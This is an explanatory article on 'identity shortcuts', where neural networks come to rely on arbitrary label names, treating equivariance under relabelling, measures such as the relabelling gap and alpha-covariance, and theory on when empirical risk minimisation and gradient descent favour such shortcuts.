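# Identity shortcuts in neural networks: why ordinary training can make a model depend on which label is which

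## What it means to depend on a label's identity

Many tasks in machine learning use labels that are only names, such as the numbers 1 and 2 for the classes in a small image-sorting problem, the variables a and b in a logical formula, or the letters for the options in a quiz. Renaming these labels consistently throughout a problem changes only the names in the correct answer. But a neural network that can tell the names apart may fit its training data by tying answers to particular names, and it then makes mistakes when the names change. An identity shortcut is a rule of this kind, which uses which label appears even though the task depends only on how the labels relate to one another.

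Suppose a model receives a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, one tagged 1 and the other 2, and must give the right tag for a third picture, of another cat or dog. It can find the tagged picture that shows the same animal and copy its tag. This is a relational rule, because it needs only the relation "same animal as" and would work with any pair of tags. But if every cat in training had tag 1 and every dog tag 2, the model can also answer 1 for cats and 2 for dogs without using the tagged pictures, which is the identity shortcut. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but only the relational rule gives the right answer when a user tags the cat 2 and the dog 1.

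In few-shot learning, where a model must handle a new task from a few examples, the tagged pictures are called the support set, the new picture is the query, and together they make an episode. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) uses almost the same illustration. In one task the model must output 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and in the other the numbers are swapped. No fixed assignment of numbers to animals solves both tasks, so the paper calls them mutually exclusive.

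"Identity shortcut" more commonly means a skip connection in a residual network, a path that adds a layer's input unchanged to its output and has nothing to do with label names. The phenomenon described here has no settled name. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) describes models that overfit to symbol identities, and work on language models often uses the term "token bias". *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) introduced the "memorization problem" in meta-learning, the study of models that learn how to learn new tasks. It defines the complete form of the problem as I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0, which means that, given the query x and the learned weights θ, the prediction ŷ carries no information about the task's own examples D.

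These terms overlap but are not equivalent. In one example from Yin and colleagues, a network must report how far an object has turned from its standard position. The task involves no arbitrary labels, but the network can memorise the standard position of every training object and ignore the examples in its support set. Conversely, a network that solves logical formulas can depend on variable names even though it has no support set to ignore.

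### Training loss, relabelling and equivariance

The usual way to train a network is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the function with the lowest average loss on the training data. In the notation of Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, with the set of candidates H written out, the chosen function is

f̂ = argmin over f in H of (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

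Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct answer, n the number of training examples and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the cat-and-dog problem, each xᵢ is a whole episode: two pictures, their tags and the query. H is the hypothesis class, the set of functions that the architecture can represent. Grunenwald and colleagues study text classifiers and stress that a model can lower this pooled loss by using any correlation in the training data, including one that disappears elsewhere. The problem with identity shortcuts is slightly different, because the sum includes renamed inputs only if they are in the training data, and if two functions in H share the lowest loss, the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

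A relabelling σ is a permutation of the labels, that is, a renaming that sends different labels to different labels. It applies to the whole input and to the correct answer. Write σx for the renamed input. A function is equivariant under relabelling if

f(σx) = σf(x) for every input x and every relabelling σ.

A function f is equivariant if renaming the labels in the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first and then renaming the labels in the output. If σ is the renaming, this means f(σx) = σf(x). A function is invariant if renaming the labels doesn't change the output, so f(σx) = f(x). Invariance is the right requirement when the output contains no labels, as when the question is whether a formula has a solution. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) states the definition of equivariance in its general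 form, f(gx) = g f(x), where g can also be a rotation, reflection or other transformation.

Let σ exchange 1 and 2, and let the query be a cat. In the original episode the cat has tag 1, and both rules output 1. In the renamed episode the cat has tag 2. The copying rule now outputs 2, which equals σ(1), as equivariance requires. The shortcut still outputs 1, so it is invariant to the renaming when it should be equivariant. An unchanged output is therefore not evidence of a sound rule in this problem.

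*EquiTabPFN* (Arbel, Salinas and Hutter, 2025) states the condition for models that receive labelled examples and unlabelled queries together. For a model f with example inputs X, their labels Y and queries X*, it requires σ⁻¹(f(X, σ(Y), X*)) = f(X, Y, X*), where σ permutes the class labels. If the examples' labels are permuted before the model predicts, undoing the permutation afterwards should give the original prediction. The paper's example is a table with the classes "red" and "blue", where it should not matter which colour comes first in the encoding.

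### Why an ordinary network can represent both rules

TabPFN, the model that Arbel and colleagues set out to repair, shows how a network can come to depend on label identity. It is a transformer for tables that takes in the labelled rows and the rows to classify, and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. It turns each labelled row into a vector Ux + Vy, where U and V are learned matrices, x contains the row's features, and y is a list with a 1 in the position of the row's class and zeros elsewhere. Vy is therefore the column of V for that class, so each class has its own learned vector. The decoder also has a fixed output unit for each class. Arbel and colleagues attribute the model's lack of equivariance mainly to the label encoding and the decoder, because both impose an order on the classes.

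A simplified network of this type can carry out either rule in the cat-and-dog problem. For the relational rule, let the tag vectors v₁ and v₂ be perpendicular and have length 1. Attention, which forms a weighted average over other items in a transformer's input, puts nearly all its weight on the tagged picture most like the query and retrieves that picture's tag vector. Output unit 1 takes the dot product of the retrieved vector with v₁, and output unit 2 takes the dot product with v₂. If the matching picture has tag 1, the scores are 1 and 0, and exchanging the tags reverses them.

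The same network implements the identity shortcut if both tag vectors are zero, so that the tags no longer reach the output, and the query's cat features connect to output unit 1 and its dog features to output unit 2. Only the weights have changed, not the architecture, so the hypothesis class contains both copying and the identity shortcut. It also contains mixtures of the two, so a network can depend on label identity to different degrees. For example, a network can add the scores from copying to the scores from the fixed assignment, or it can copy with tag vectors of unequal length and so favor one tag whenever the pictures are hard to match.

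The network needs separate vectors for the two labels, because with v₁ = v₂ it could not tell a cat tagged 1 from a cat tagged 2, and copying would be impossible. Işık and Li describe this as a trade-off in standard designs: the vectors must encode identity so that the model can distinguish symbols, but any reliance on that identity makes the model less robust to renaming.

### Class numbers in the output and symbols in the input

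An ordinary image classifier takes a picture and returns a class number. Its input contains no labels, so σx is x, and equivariance would require f(x) = σf(x) for every σ. No class number satisfies this when there are two or more classes. The classifier therefore has to assign cats a particular number, and doing so is not a shortcut.

The symmetry is a property of the learning algorithm. Let S be a training set, A(S) the function that algorithm A learns from it, and σ any permutation of the labels. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) calls a learner label-permutation equivariant if A(σ(S)) = σ∘A(S), meaning that renaming the classes in the training set only renames the learned function's outputs. For a randomized learner, the two sides need only have the same probability distribution. Gradient descent has this property when the final layer's initial weights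 are drawn independently from one distribution, since no output unit then starts with an advantage. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) considers hypothesis classes defined with arbitrary label names 1 to k. It starts from the similar premise that, without prior knowledge, any matching of those names to the real classes is as reasonable as any other.

A symmetric learning algorithm, one that treats all tags alike, can still learn a function that depends on which tag is which. If every cat in training has tag 1, the algorithm may learn the identity shortcut "1 for cats". If every cat had tag 2 instead, it would learn the shortcut "2 for cats" with the same probability.

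Identity shortcuts become a concern once labels appear in the input. In few-shot learning and in models such as TabPFN, the input includes labelled examples, and the model answers with the same labels. The model needs these labels because, as *Message Passing Neural Processes* (2020) points out, a classifier whose predictions do not depend on the labelling scheme does no better than chance on average over all permutations of the class names.

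Labels can also be symbols within the problem. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) uses linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what holds at successive moments. One of its formulas requires a to hold now and b to hold at the next step. A correct solution is the trace "a, then b, then anything". Swapping the two names gives a formula that requires b now and a next, with the solution "b, then a, then anything". The model must write the symbols in its answer, so the requirement is equivariance. The requirement would be invariance if the model only had to decide whether some trace satisfies the formula. Logicians call the two versions of the formula alpha-equivalent, and the renaming alpha-renaming.

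### When relabelling is a symmetry of the task

Işık and colleagues divide a model's vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, which can be renamed, and all other tokens, such as operators and delimiters, which stay fixed. They call a set of tokens interchangeable if renaming them in both a problem and its correct answer gives a correct answer to the renamed problem. This condition also works as a practical test. It must hold for every problem and every renaming, so one failure shows that the tokens are not interchangeable.

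Bound variables pass the test because they are only placeholders inside an expression. The function that takes x to x + 1 is the same as the function that takes y to y + 1. Digits used as quantities fail, since exchanging 3 and 5 in "3 + 4 = 7" gives the false statement "5 + 4 = 7". But the digits 1 and 2 pass when they are tags for a cat and a dog. Whether a symbol passes depends on its role in the task, so the same character may be only a name in one problem and carry a value in another.

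Cases are harder when the labels are words. If a model classifies film reviews as "positive" or "negative", swapping the two words makes "negative" the label for an enthusiastic review, which is false in English. But if a user supplies example reviews with the words deliberately swapped, the task is ambiguous, because the words could be codes that the examples define or could keep their usual meaning. A model that sticks to the usual meaning has not clearly made an error. Işık and colleagues note a milder version in computer code, where variables for an electricity bill and a water bill may be interchangeable for the program but mean different things to a reader. In a medical example from Yin and colleagues, a system recommends prescriptions from symptoms and a patient's history. Its prescriptions cannot be shuffled at random, because symptoms and prescriptions have a real connection.

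Some tasks allow only certain renamings of their tokens. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact criterion for which ones. The tasks it covers include associative recall, where a model reads a sequence "a b … a" and must continue with b, the token that followed the earlier a. Renaming a to u and b to v throughout leaves the rule intact, so a model that reads "u v … u" must answer v. Other tasks also depend on fixed relations among tokens, such as pairs that the model must memorize. If R is the set of related tuples, a permutation π of the tokens is admissible when, for every tuple w, w is in R if and only if π(w) is in R.

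A fixed relation between tokens can reduce the number of permutations that preserve a task. Four tokens have 24 permutations, but if the task contains the fixed pairs {a, b} and {c, d}, only the 8 that send each pair to one of these pairs preserve it. Each pair can keep or swap its members (2 × 2 ways), and the pairs can stay in place or trade places (2 ways). The other 16 permutations produce a different task, in which the fixed pairs are either {a, c} and {b, d} or {a, d} and {b, c}. A test that used all 24 would treat those two tasks as equivalent to the original and count a model's correct knowledge of the pairs as a defect.

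Relabelling tests must also respect the types of label, renaming colours as colours and variables as variables. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) examines systems that combine a neural network with fixed logical rules. One benchmark describes objects by colour, shape, material and size, with 2, 3, 2 and 3 possible values. An earlier definition of symmetry assumed one shared pool of values, and the most direct way to apply it is to pad the four lists to equal length and permute them as if they were one list. On this benchmark, the padded test classifies 90.91% of the pairs of alternative solutions as unconnected by any symmetry, compared with 0% under each properly typed definition. The padded test's result also changes with the order of the attributes in a configuration file.

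Whether renaming preserves correct answers is separate from how often the renamed problems occur. Arbel and colleagues therefore state a separate assumption that the probability of a dataset must not change when its class labels do. The cat-and-dog problem with fixed tags violates this assumption, even though renaming preserves every correct answer.

Wang and colleagues classify the symmetry built into a model by comparing it with the true function. With rotated digits, for example, a 0 turned upside down is still a 0, so the symmetry is correct there. A 6 becomes a 9, so the symmetry is incorrect. An upside-down 4 does not occur in the data, and they call such cases extrinsic. If every training cat has tag 1, all episodes with swapped tags are extrinsic in this sense, so the training data are consistent with both the relational rule and the shortcut.

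### Measuring the dependence

The simplest measure is the relabelling gap, which is accuracy on the original labels minus accuracy after relabelling. In the cat-and-dog problem, the pure shortcut has a gap of 1 when the test swaps the tags, and the relational rule has a gap of 0. The gap depends on how the tester relabels. If a coin toss decides whether to swap the tags in each episode, half the episodes are unchanged and the shortcut's gap falls to 0.5.

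A model can depend on a label's identity and still show a gap of zero. For example, suppose a quiz model always answers A on a test whose correct answers are spread equally over A, B, C and D. It scores 25% before the letters are shuffled and about 25% afterwards, even though its answers depend only on the letter. The gap detects dependence that helps accuracy on the original labels and hurts it on the new ones. To find other kinds, a tester has to compare the model's answers to individual problems before and after the shuffle.

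Işık and colleagues designed a score for that comparison, alpha-covariance. The tester writes out P renamed copies of one problem, collects the model's answer to each, and undoes the renaming in every answer. If the model is equivariant, all the results are now the same. With U the number of distinct results,

alpha-covariance = 1 − (U − 1)/(P − 1).

The score is 1 when all the answers agree and 0 when no two do. A problem that uses k of n available names has n!/(n − k)! renamed copies, counting the original. If it uses all five of five available names, it has 120 copies.

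Suppose a model gives one answer to 119 of these copies and a different answer to the remaining one. Then U = 2 and the score is 1 − 1/119, or about 0.992. If the model instead gives one answer to 60 copies and another to the other 60, U and the score are the same, because the formula counts distinct answers and ignores how often each occurs. The probability that two copies drawn at random receive the same answer would distinguish the two cases, since it is about 0.98 in the first and 0.50 in the second.

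The same defect makes the score nearly useless for tasks with few possible answers. In a version of the cat-and-dog problem with five animals and five tags, a model that uses the pure shortcut gives the same tag on all 120 copies. Undoing the renamings turns that tag into each of the five tags, so U = 5 and the score is 1 − 4/119, or 0.966, even though the model never uses the support set. With a yes-or-no answer and 120 copies, the score cannot fall below 0.992. Alpha-covariance suits long outputs such as traces and proofs, where a model can give many different answers.

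The score also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. A model that makes the same mistake on every copy gets a perfect 1. Many problems have several correct answers. For example, "a or b" is true if a is true, and also if b is. A model that switches between correct answers as the names change scores lower. Işık and Li report an extreme case in propositional logic, where GPT-5.2 solved 99.73% of the problems correctly but had an alpha-covariance of 1.03% on those with five names. This low score shows that the model's outputs varied, but renaming may not have caused all of the variation. A model that samples its output at random can give different answers to the same text, so a tester also needs to run the problem repeatedly with its names unchanged.

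## Theory: when the training loss permits or prefers the shortcut

Empirical risk minimisation can select an identity shortcut only if no other function in the hypothesis class has a lower training loss. To compare the shortcut with the relational rule in the cat-and-dog problem, let p be the fraction of training episodes in which the cat has tag 1 and the dog has tag 2. Let ε be the fraction in which the relational rule picks the wrong tag, for example because a blurred picture leads it to match the query with the wrong animal. If the network can always tell a cat from a dog, the shortcut "1 for cats, 2 for dogs" errs in the other 1 − p of the training episodes. Whether a real training run reaches the lowest loss, and which function it settles on if several share that loss, depends on the optimiser.

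### Four versions of the cat-and-dog problem

If p = 1 and ε = 0, the shortcut and the relational rule fit the training data equally well, and adding a million more episodes with cats tagged 1 does not change that. Adding a single episode with the tags swapped does, because the shortcut gets it wrong and the relational rule gets it right. But in a training set of 10,000 episodes, that one episode makes their error rates differ by only 0.01 percentage points.

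When the relational rule is imperfect, the shortcut wins outright if 1 − p is less than ε. Suppose that 95% of cats have tag 1 and that the relational rule errs in 8% of episodes. The error rates then depend on how the tags are assigned:

| Assignment of tags | Shortcut | Relational rule |
|---|---|---|
| As in training (95% of cats have tag 1) | 5% | 8% |
| At random in each episode | 50% | 8% |
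| Reversed (every cat has tag 2) | 100% | 8% |

The shortcut would also score best on a held-out test set with the same 95% regularity, so ordinary validation would not reveal the problem. With random tags, the shortcut's relabelling gap is 45 percentage points and the relational rule's is zero.

When the training tags are random and data are plentiful, the shortcut is wrong half the time, as is any rule that ignores the tags. The relational rule therefore has the lower loss whenever ε is below one half.

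Random tags are much less effective if the training set rarely repeats a combination of classes. Suppose that there are many kinds of animal and that each episode uses two of them. A network with enough capacity can store a lookup table with one tagging for each pair, choosing whichever tagging was more common in training. If a pair appears only once, the table reproduces its tagging and has zero training error. If it appears three times, the taggings all agree with probability 1/4, and otherwise one of the three disagrees with the majority, so the expected training error is 3/4 × 1/3 = 25%. With five appearances it is 31%. For an odd number of appearances m the general formula is

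1/2 − C(m − 1, (m − 1)/2) / 2^m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The error climbs slowly towards 50%, and at 101 appearances it is still 46%.

With 100 kinds of animal there are 4,950 pairs. If 1,000 training episodes draw their pairs at random, about 82% of the episodes involve a pair that appears only once, and the lookup table has an expected training error of about 4.6%. That is lower than the error of a relational rule that is wrong 8% of the time, although the table performs at chance on new episodes. With 10,000 episodes the table's training error rises to about 24%, and the relational rule has the lower error. Rajendran and colleagues' condition that no fixed assignment should solve all the tasks therefore has to hold in the training set itself, and a task-generating process that could have produced both taggings of every pair is not enough.

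### When the loss can mix the two rules

A model that combines the two rules can have a lower loss than one that uses either rule alone. Suppose the two rules err independently, with p = 0.95 and ε = 0.08 as before. They agree in 87.8% of episodes, where their shared answer is correct with probability 0.995. In the other 12.2%, the shortcut is right with probability 0.62. A model that outputs these probabilities has an average log loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) of 0.106. The best model that uses only the shortcut has a log loss of 0.199, and the best that uses only the relational rule has 0.279. Minimising log loss therefore produces a model that uses both rules and gives the shortcut's answer the higher probability when they disagree.

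Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses this situation for logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which penalises large weights. The model receives two signals, Z and S, each equal to +1 or −1, and predicts a label Y from the sign of w_Z·Z + w_S·S. Z is noisy but has the same relation to Y in all groups of data, while the reliability of S varies between groups. In the cat-and-dog problem, Z is the relational rule's answer and S is the shortcut's. Li measures each signal's strength by its correlation with Y, which is γ = 1 − 2ε for the relational signal and ρ = 2p − 1 for the shortcut. The theorem states that if ρ exceeds γ in training, the model with the lowest penalised loss always outputs the shortcut's answer. This is the same threshold as 1 − p < ε. The example meets this condition, since ρ is 0.90 and γ is 0.84.

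The proof rests on a comparison between each model and a copy with its two weights exchanged. The exchange matters only in episodes where the signals disagree, and the difference in loss works out as

L(w_Z, w_S) − L(w_S, w_Z) = ((ρ − γ)/2)(w_Z − w_S).

If ρ is greater than γ, any model that gives more weight to the relational signal has a higher loss than its exchanged copy. The ridge penalty cannot change this, because it is the same for both models.

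Below the threshold, the shortcut can still affect the model. With p = 0.80 and ε = 0.08, the relational rule is right in 74% of the cases where the two rules disagree, so the model with the lowest log loss follows it. But that model's confidence falls from 98% when the rules agree to 74% when they disagree, so renaming the tags changes its confidence without changing its answer. Li proves a related result for a perfect relational signal (ε = 0) and a shortcut with ρ strictly between 0 and 1. The ridge-penalised model gives the shortcut a positive weight, but less than it gives the relational signal, and it classifies every input correctly even when the shortcut reverses.

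Li also distinguishes whether a model learns the shortcut from whether the shortcut makes it less accurate on new data. The shortcut does worse than the relational signal on new data only if its correlation there is below γ, and worse than chance only if that correlation is negative. In one simulation, training used γ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.80. On test data with ρ = −0.30, the shortcut rule errs 65% of the time. With ρ = 0.70, it errs 15% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the relational signal. In the cat-and-dog example, the shortcut remains more accurate as long as more than 92% of cats have tag 1.

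The amount of data the switch requires depends on the difference between the two signals. If a learner picks whichever of the two rules has the lower training error on n examples, Li's bound guarantees that it picks the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ − γ)²/8). For a difference of 0.25, as in the simulation, 600 examples guarantee a probability of at least 99%. For the difference of 0.06 in the cat-and-dog example, guaranteeing at least 95% takes about 6,700 episodes. More training data from the same source therefore makes the learner more certain to pick the shortcut.

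The model is very small and is given both signals, whereas a neural network has to learn to compare pictures before it has a relational signal to use. Li's experiments use only synthetic data from the same model, so they check the algebra but don't show where the threshold lies for a real network.

### Averaging over relabellings

The shortcut had an advantage in these examples because the training data were lopsided or had few repeats. A general theorem covers the opposite case, where relabelling does not change the data distribution.

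Suppose that a model f outputs a probability for each label. Let G be a set of relabellings that includes the inverse of each member and the combination of any two, such as all permutations of the tags. The un-renamed average of f is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ σ⁻¹f(σx), summed over every σ in G.

One computes f̄ by renaming the labels in the input, applying the model f, undoing the renaming in the output, and averaging the results over all renamings. The function f̄ is equivariant even if f is not. For any renaming τ, f̄(τx) is the average of σ⁻¹f(στx) over all σ in G. Writing ρ for στ turns each term into τρ⁻¹f(ρx). As σ runs through G, so does ρ, so the average equals τf̄(x).

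The theorem needs three conditions:

- Renaming an input X together with its correct answer Y does not change their joint distribution.
- The loss is convex in the prediction, so the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses.
- The loss treats all labels alike, so ℓ(σq, σy) = ℓ(q, y) for any prediction q.

The expected loss of f̄ is then no higher than that of f. By convexity, and then by the equal treatment of labels,

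ℓ(f̄(x), y) ≤ (1/|G|) Σ ℓ(σ⁻¹f(σx), y) = (1/|G|) Σ ℓ(f(σx), σy).

We now take the expectation over the data. Since (σX, σY) has the same distribution as (X, Y), the expected value of every term on the right is the expected loss of f. The average of these values is too, which proves the result.

For example, suppose a problem has three tags and G contains the three relabellings that shift the tags around a circle. A model gives the correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the three versions of one episode. The log losses are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.607. The averaged model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on every version, so its log loss is 0.511.

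Convexity is essential here. Classification error is not convex, so averaging can increase it. Suppose instead that the correct answer's probabilities on the three versions are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and that the remaining probability always goes to the same wrong answer once the renaming is undone. The original model is right on two of the three versions. The averaged model gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.43, so it is wrong on all three.

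Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, prove the theorem for invariant outputs, where there is no renaming to undo. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, derive a similar inequality from a statistical argument. An input's orbit is the set of all its renamed versions, and the average of f over the orbit is the expected value of f when the orbit is known but the version is not. Averaging therefore removes the variation within each orbit and keeps the variation between orbits. Chen, Dobriban and Lee compare this to the Rao–Blackwell theorem, a classical result on improving an estimator by removing variation irrelevant to the quantity being estimated.

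Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, give the exact size of the improvement for squared error. They split any function f into its un-renamed average f̄ and a remainder f − f̄, and show that the two parts are orthogonal (the expected product of their outputs is zero). If the true function is equivariant and any noise has mean zero and is independent of the input, the expected loss of f exceeds that of f̄ by the average squared size of the remainder. In the example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, counting only the error in the correct answer's probability, the squared error falls from 0.22 to 0.16, and the difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three probabilities.

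### Why the theorem does not protect a training set

A population minimiser is a function with the lowest expected loss over the whole data distribution. If one exists, and the hypothesis class contains the un-renamed average of each of its members, the theorem implies that at least one minimiser is equivariant, because averaging any minimiser in this way produces an equivariant one. Under Elesedy and Zaidi's conditions, every minimiser of squared error is equivariant, except possibly on inputs with probability zero, because any other dependence on names would add to the loss.

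Real architectures may not satisfy the closure condition, because a single network may be unable to compute the average over many runs of a network of the same size. For example, if the class contained only the three-tag model above and its renamed versions, all of them would have a mean log loss of 0.607 on that episode, and the average, which has a lower loss, would lie outside the class.

A finite training set is a more serious obstacle, because the theorem requires relabelling to leave the data unchanged. When relabelling changes the data, averaging can raise the training loss, even if the process that generated the data is symmetric. For a pair of animals that appears once, the lookup table gives the observed tag a probability of 1, for a log loss of zero. Its un-renamed average gives each tag a probability of 1/2, for a log loss of 0.693.

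Lyle and colleagues do prove a version for finite training sets, but for the augmented loss, which averages the ordinary loss over all renamed copies of each training example. The lookup table is wrong half the time under this loss, because both taggings of every pair occur equally often. They also show that, for a fixed function and a symmetric data distribution, the augmented loss has the same expected value as the ordinary loss and no greater variance. But they caution that minimising the augmented loss does not guarantee a symmetric function, except in cases such as a linear model with a strictly convex loss.

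The number of renamed copies grows from 120 for five tags to 3,628,800 for ten. *Data Augmentation* (2026) studies density estimation and regression with a fixed, finite set of basis functions. It finds that a small random subset of the transformations achieves the same optimal rate of learning in expectation as the full set. However, exact invariance for a sufficiently expressive class requires averaging over every transformation.

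The theorem's conclusion fails on lopsided data, even with infinitely many episodes. With p = 0.95 as before, a shortcut that assigns probability 1 to its answer has a squared error of 0.05, counting only the correct answer's probability. The ordinary un-renamed average assigns 1/2 to each tag, which raises the error to 0.25.

Beck and Ochs (2026), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, show that averaging avoids this if each version of an input is weighted by how often it occurs in the data, rather than equally. In the cat-and-dog problem, the shortcut's answer for the usual tagging gets a weight of 0.95, and its answer for the swapped tagging, with the renaming undone, gets 0.05. The new function then translates the result into the current episode's tags. It gives the correct tag a probability of 0.95 under both taggings, and its squared error is 0.0025. This translation depends on which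 animal has which tag, so the new function uses the support set, which the shortcut ignores.

This result requires the true answer to be an equivariant function of the input, apart from noise that is independent of the input. Whether the cat-and-dog problem meets this condition depends on why the relational rule errs. If the tagged pictures are clear and the network is bad at matching them, the condition holds, and a better network could find an equivariant rule with no errors. If the tagged pictures are too blurred to show which animal has which tag, the condition fails. Then the fact that 95% of cats have tag 1 is useful evidence about the answer, and the best possible predictor for the training distribution uses it.

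*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) finds the same division in a more general setting. It compares ERM with a method that looks for features whose relation to the answer stays the same across several training environments. If the environments differ only in how often each input occurs, and each input keeps its correct answer, both methods approach the same solution as the data grow. The clear-picture case is of this kind as long as both taggings occur in training. If a misleading feature is correlated with the answer because the two share a hidden cause, or because the answer influences the feature, ERM still uses that feature even with infinite data. The theorems for this second case cover linear and polynomial models. For identity shortcuts, these results suggest that more data remove the dependence on names only when the input contains enough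 information to determine the answer without them.

### What a symmetric hypothesis class gains

Another remedy is to exclude the shortcut from the hypothesis class. If H contains only equivariant functions, the fixed assignment "1 for cats" is no longer available and the tie at p = 1 disappears. Chen, Dobriban and Lee illustrate the value of such a restriction with a single observation from a normal distribution with variance 1. Without further knowledge, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean is the observation itself. If the distribution must be symmetric around zero, its mean must be zero, so the restricted estimate is exactly right.

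For larger classes, theorists usually compare upper bounds on the error. One family, called PAC-Bayes bounds, treats learning as a move from one probability distribution over functions to another. The distribution P is fixed before training and Q is the result of training. McAllester's bound, which Beck and Ochs use, states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

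true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1)],

where both errors are averages over functions drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. It acts as a charge for fitting the data by selecting a few functions out of many.

The divergence term changes the comparison between the lookup table and the relational rule. Suppose there are 1,000 training episodes, each with a different pair of animals and random tags. Let P put half its probability on the relational rule and spread the other half evenly over all possible lookup tables. If Q is spread evenly over the tables that fit the training set, the divergence is 1,001 × ln 2, or about 694. One factor of ln 2 comes from the half of P given to tables, and the other 1,000 come from the two possible taggings of each pair. With δ = 0.05, the tables have a training error of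 0, a bound of 59% and a true error of 50%. The relational rule has a divergence of only ln 2, a training error of 8% and a bound of about 16%. ERM would therefore choose a table, while a learner that minimised the bound would choose the relational rule.

Lyle and colleagues prove that averaging over a symmetry cannot increase the divergence, because it can map several functions to the same symmetric one, which leaves Q defined over fewer distinct functions. Beck and Ochs extend this to distributions that are not symmetric and to transformations such as unlimited translations, for which no uniform average exists. *Permutation Equivariant Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using covering numbers, which count how many functions are needed to approximate every member of a class to a given accuracy. Averaging shrinks the class and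 lowers this count.

Beck and Ochs emphasise that a smaller complexity term does not by itself mean a smaller error. For example, a class might contain only two functions, "1 for cats" and "2 for cats". Averaging either function equally over the two taggings produces the same coin toss, so the divergence falls to zero. But if every training cat has tag 1, the error on such data rises from 0 to 50%. Restricting the class to symmetric functions helps when the restricted class still contains a good rule.

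In an experiment by Lyle and colleagues, the less symmetric network had a much lower training error but a much higher test error. The task was to sort laser scans of household objects into ten classes, and the order of the points in each file was irrelevant. A fully connected network, which can depend on the order, had a training error of 0.2% and a test error of 65%. A network that ignores the order had a training error of 24% and a test error of 24.5%. The PAC-Bayes bound was 1.75 for the first network, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1, and 0.533 for the second. The irrelevant names in this experiment are positions in a list. The networks also differ in how they combine the points, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference.

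Beck and Ochs compared equivariant networks with ordinary ones on eight combinations of dataset and symmetry, including rotations, changes of scale and translations. The equivariant networks had bounds 10.4% to 34.2% lower than the ordinary networks, and estimated errors 1.5% to 41.5% lower. The sizes of these two reductions did not correspond closely. For three-dimensional objects under rotation, the divergence fell by 89.2% but the error by only 2.0%. None of the eight tests involved renaming labels.

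Elesedy and Zaidi object that upper bounds of this kind cannot establish a strict benefit. Standard training might find a nearly symmetric function on many common distributions anyway, in which case building in the symmetry would gain nothing. They therefore calculate the exact gain for linear regression. If the true function is invariant to permuting the d input coordinates, and the number of examples n exceeds d + 1, averaging the fitted model lowers its expected squared error by

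σ²(d − 1)/(n − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the inputs are independent normal variables with equal variance. For ten coordinates, the gain is 0.23σ² with 50 examples and 0.018σ² with 500. An ordinary linear model can therefore learn the symmetry from data, but it pays for this with extra error until the data are plentiful.

When there are fewer examples than coordinates, averaging still helps even without noise. Many linear functions then fit the training set perfectly, and Elesedy and Zaidi study the one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent also favours. For ten coordinates and five examples, averaging this function lowers its expected squared error by 21% of the variance of the true output. The training error is already zero before averaging, so one can't tell from it that the function lacks the symmetry.

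All these gains depend on choosing the right symmetry. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) restates a lower bound by Wang and colleagues on the error of classifiers that must give the same answer to every version of an input. At best, such a classifier gives the most common correct answer among those versions and is wrong on the rest. For example, a model that treats the digits 3 and 5 as interchangeable must give the same verdict on a true sum and on the false sum produced by swapping them. If the two sums occur equally often, the model is wrong on at least half of them, however much data it has.

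## Theory: which solution gradient training reaches

When every training cat has tag 1, the identity shortcut, the relational rule, and a lookup table that stores every episode all have the same training loss. Which one the network learns then depends on its starting weights and the path gradient descent takes from them. We can learn a lot about that path from symmetry arguments, though many of them describe the training algorithm rather than the function it learns.

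### Equivariant algorithms and equivariant functions

Gradient descent is usually equivariant, meaning that it treats all labels alike, but it can learn a function that is not, such as "output 1 for cats".

To see why gradient descent is equivariant, take a network in which each tag has its own input vector and its own output unit, as in TabPFN, and write θ for all its weights. For every relabelling σ there is a rearrangement P of the weights that moves each tag's vector and output unit to the tag's new name. The rearranged network gives the renamed answer to the renamed input:

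f_Pθ(σx) = σf_θ(x).

If the loss treats all labels alike, the weights Pθ have the same loss on the renamed training set σS as the weights θ have on S. Since P only reorders the weights, it reorders the gradient in the same way. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore satisfies

Pθ − η∇L_σS(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L_S(θ)).

Let σ rename the tags in the training data S, and let P rearrange the weights θ to match. If one training step on S takes θ to θ′, then one step on σS takes Pθ to Pθ′, and the same correspondence holds after any number of steps. If the initial weights for different tags are drawn independently from the same distribution, Pθ is as likely a starting point as θ. Training on σS is therefore as likely to produce the renamed version of a function as training on S is to produce the original.

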